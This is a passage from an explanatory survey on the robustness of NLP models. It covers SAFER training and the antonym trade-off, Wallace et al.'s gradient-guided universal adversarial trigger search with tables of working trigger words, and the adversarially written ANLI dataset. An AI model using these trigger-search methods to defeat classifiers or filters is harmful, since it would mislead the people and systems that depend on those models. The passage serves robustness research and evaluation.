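SAFER made every model 5 to 11 points more vulnerable to antonyms. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, had little effect on three of the models and made BERT less vulnerable on Quora's questions. Strong training towards invariance therefore risks this trade-off, but adversarial training does not always cause it. The trade-off also depends on the kind of label-changing edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, they found the trade-off on Quora's questions but no significant one on MultiNLI.

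Their explanation is that distance between sentences, as the model or a set of word vectors measures it, does not match difference in meaning. Let x_s be a copy of x with synonyms and x_a a copy with an antonym. The trouble arises when

d(x, x_s) > d(x, x_a), although O(x_s) = O(x) and O(x_a) ≠ O(x)

A model trained to give the same answer throughout the region covering a word's synonyms will also give that answer for any antonym in that region. The synonym lists may have contributed to this problem. Chen and colleagues built them from each word's nearest neighbors among GloVe vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Antonyms often occur in similar contexts too, so some of the "synonyms" used in training may have been nearly opposite in meaning.

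The antonym scores probably overstate the harm because software made the substitutions and nobody checked every label. When an antonym doesn't change the label, a more stable model is right to keep its answer, but the attack still counts as a success. Some of SAFER's 5 to 11 points could come from such cases.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. They add a training penalty that moves the model's internal representation of a text towards that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version. Held-out accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary training on both tasks. Antonym attacks succeeded far less often, and synonym attacks somewhat less often, though SAFER remained the better defense against synonyms. However, the training and the test used the same kinds of word swap, so, as with fine-tuning on CheckList templates, the results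 are weak evidence about how the model would handle new kinds of edit.

### What a search can find that a tester would miss

CheckList depends on somebody thinking of the right test. A search does not, and this makes attacks useful for discovery as well as for security. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string of words that would push a model towards a chosen label when added to *any* input. In symbols, they looked for the trigger t that minimizes the average loss L for the target label ỹ over many texts x:

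minimize over t: average of L(ỹ, f(t followed by x))

The search starts from a placeholder such as "the the the" and improves it one word at a time. Trying every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so it uses the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in a word's vector. If e is the vector of the current word and e′ that of a possible replacement, then:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · gradient

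The search tries the replacements with the lowest estimates, keeps the best, and repeats until the trigger stops improving. Unlike TextFooler, the search requires access to the model's parameters, but the finished trigger can also work on other models.

For SNLI, one word in front of the hypothesis was enough. The search used ESIM and a version of the Decomposable Attention model. The last column shows another version of Decomposable Attention, with different word representations, that the search never consulted. The figures are accuracies before and after adding the word:

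| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% → 0.03% | 90.9% → 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 89.5% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 0.8% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 84.6% → 6.1% | 83.0% → 28.9% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3% → 73.3% | 85.2% → 60.7% |

When "nobody" was added to the front of entailed hypotheses, the simpler Decomposable Attention model labeled 99.43% of them contradictions. This number is a doubtful measure of oversensitivity, because a reader might also take a stray "nobody" as a negation. That doubt applies less to "championship", which is not a negating word.

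The trigger words are more informative than the success rates. Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by how strongly each predicts a label. The trigger "nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and the other triggers also tended to rank high. The search had found the same annotation artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found by counting words in the data, and it showed that the models used them. Artifacts also worked as triggers without any search. When Wallace and colleagues put "no", "tv" or "naked", three of the words most typical of contradictions, in front of entailed hypotheses, the simpler Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on them fell below 4%.

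No trigger word did much to turn pairs with other labels into "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, as McCoy and colleagues had found. A fixed trigger cannot match the words of every premise, so it cannot exploit that shortcut.

In reading comprehension, the triggers exposed a pattern that word counts would not have shown. A string of words around "new york", placed at the start of the passage, made a model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to the word "where", the trigger worked every time. The model's answer apparently depended mostly on whether a phrase of the right type appeared in a suitable context, and little on what the question was about. A tester who knows this can write an ordinary CheckList test for it, with a fixed edit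 and an interpretable failure rate.

Many triggers are gibberish. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper that tries to produce natural-sounding triggers, notes that simple heuristics can detect such strings. Being easy to detect matters for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but less for a researcher who wants to know what the model relies on.

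Security is also the one purpose that requires a search for damaging inputs. A spammer keeps varying a message until one version gets through, so a filter that fails on 2% of arbitrary edits may offer little protection. *Beyond Accuracy* says that CheckList cannot directly address worst-case security issues. Contrast sets can't either, because they contain only a few edits of each example, written without searching for the most damaging ones.

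A failed search is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. If the labels are correct, the attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of examples where some permitted edit would make the model fail. Certified training methods such as SAFER aim to guarantee that no edit of a given kind changes the prediction. The guarantee covers only edits of that kind. The antonym results show that a model can become more robust to those edits while getting worse at detecting changes in meaning.

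### People who write against a model

Some datasets combine a human writer with a model in the loop. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, the best known of these for NLI. People wrote examples intended to defeat the current model. The researchers then trained a new model, set aside a new test set and started another round. There were three rounds, each harder than the last.

ANLI resembles a contrast set because people write the text and the correct label can be any of the three NLI labels, but the model's failures guide the writing, as in an attack. The writers can do far more than swap synonyms, as TextFooler does, and are less likely to produce nonsense. But their examples are not small edits of existing ones, so a wrong answer does not show which change the model missed.

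ANLI has stayed difficult. Among the models fine-tuned by Gupta and colleagues that were at least 85% accurate on their own test sets, the best scores on ANLI's three rounds were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. Guessing gives about 33%. The T5 model trained on WANLI did slightly better, at 70.1%, 58.9% and 52.7%. These scores are not estimates of how often a model fails on ordinary text, because ANLI's writers were looking for failures.

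ANLI also runs the risk that examples written against one model may not be hard for another. Gardner and colleagues avoided this by writing contrast sets without using a model. The effect can be large for an automatic attack, as when BERT scored 87.9% on reviews that had fooled another network. ANLI's repeated rounds reduce the dependence on any single model, but the examples in each round still reflect the weaknesses of the model they were written against.

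A low score on ANLI also doesn't show which skills a model lacks. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labeled the examples in all three development sets by hand according to the kinds of inference they require. Developers can use these labels to compare models on each kind of inference, much as they would read a CheckList row by row.
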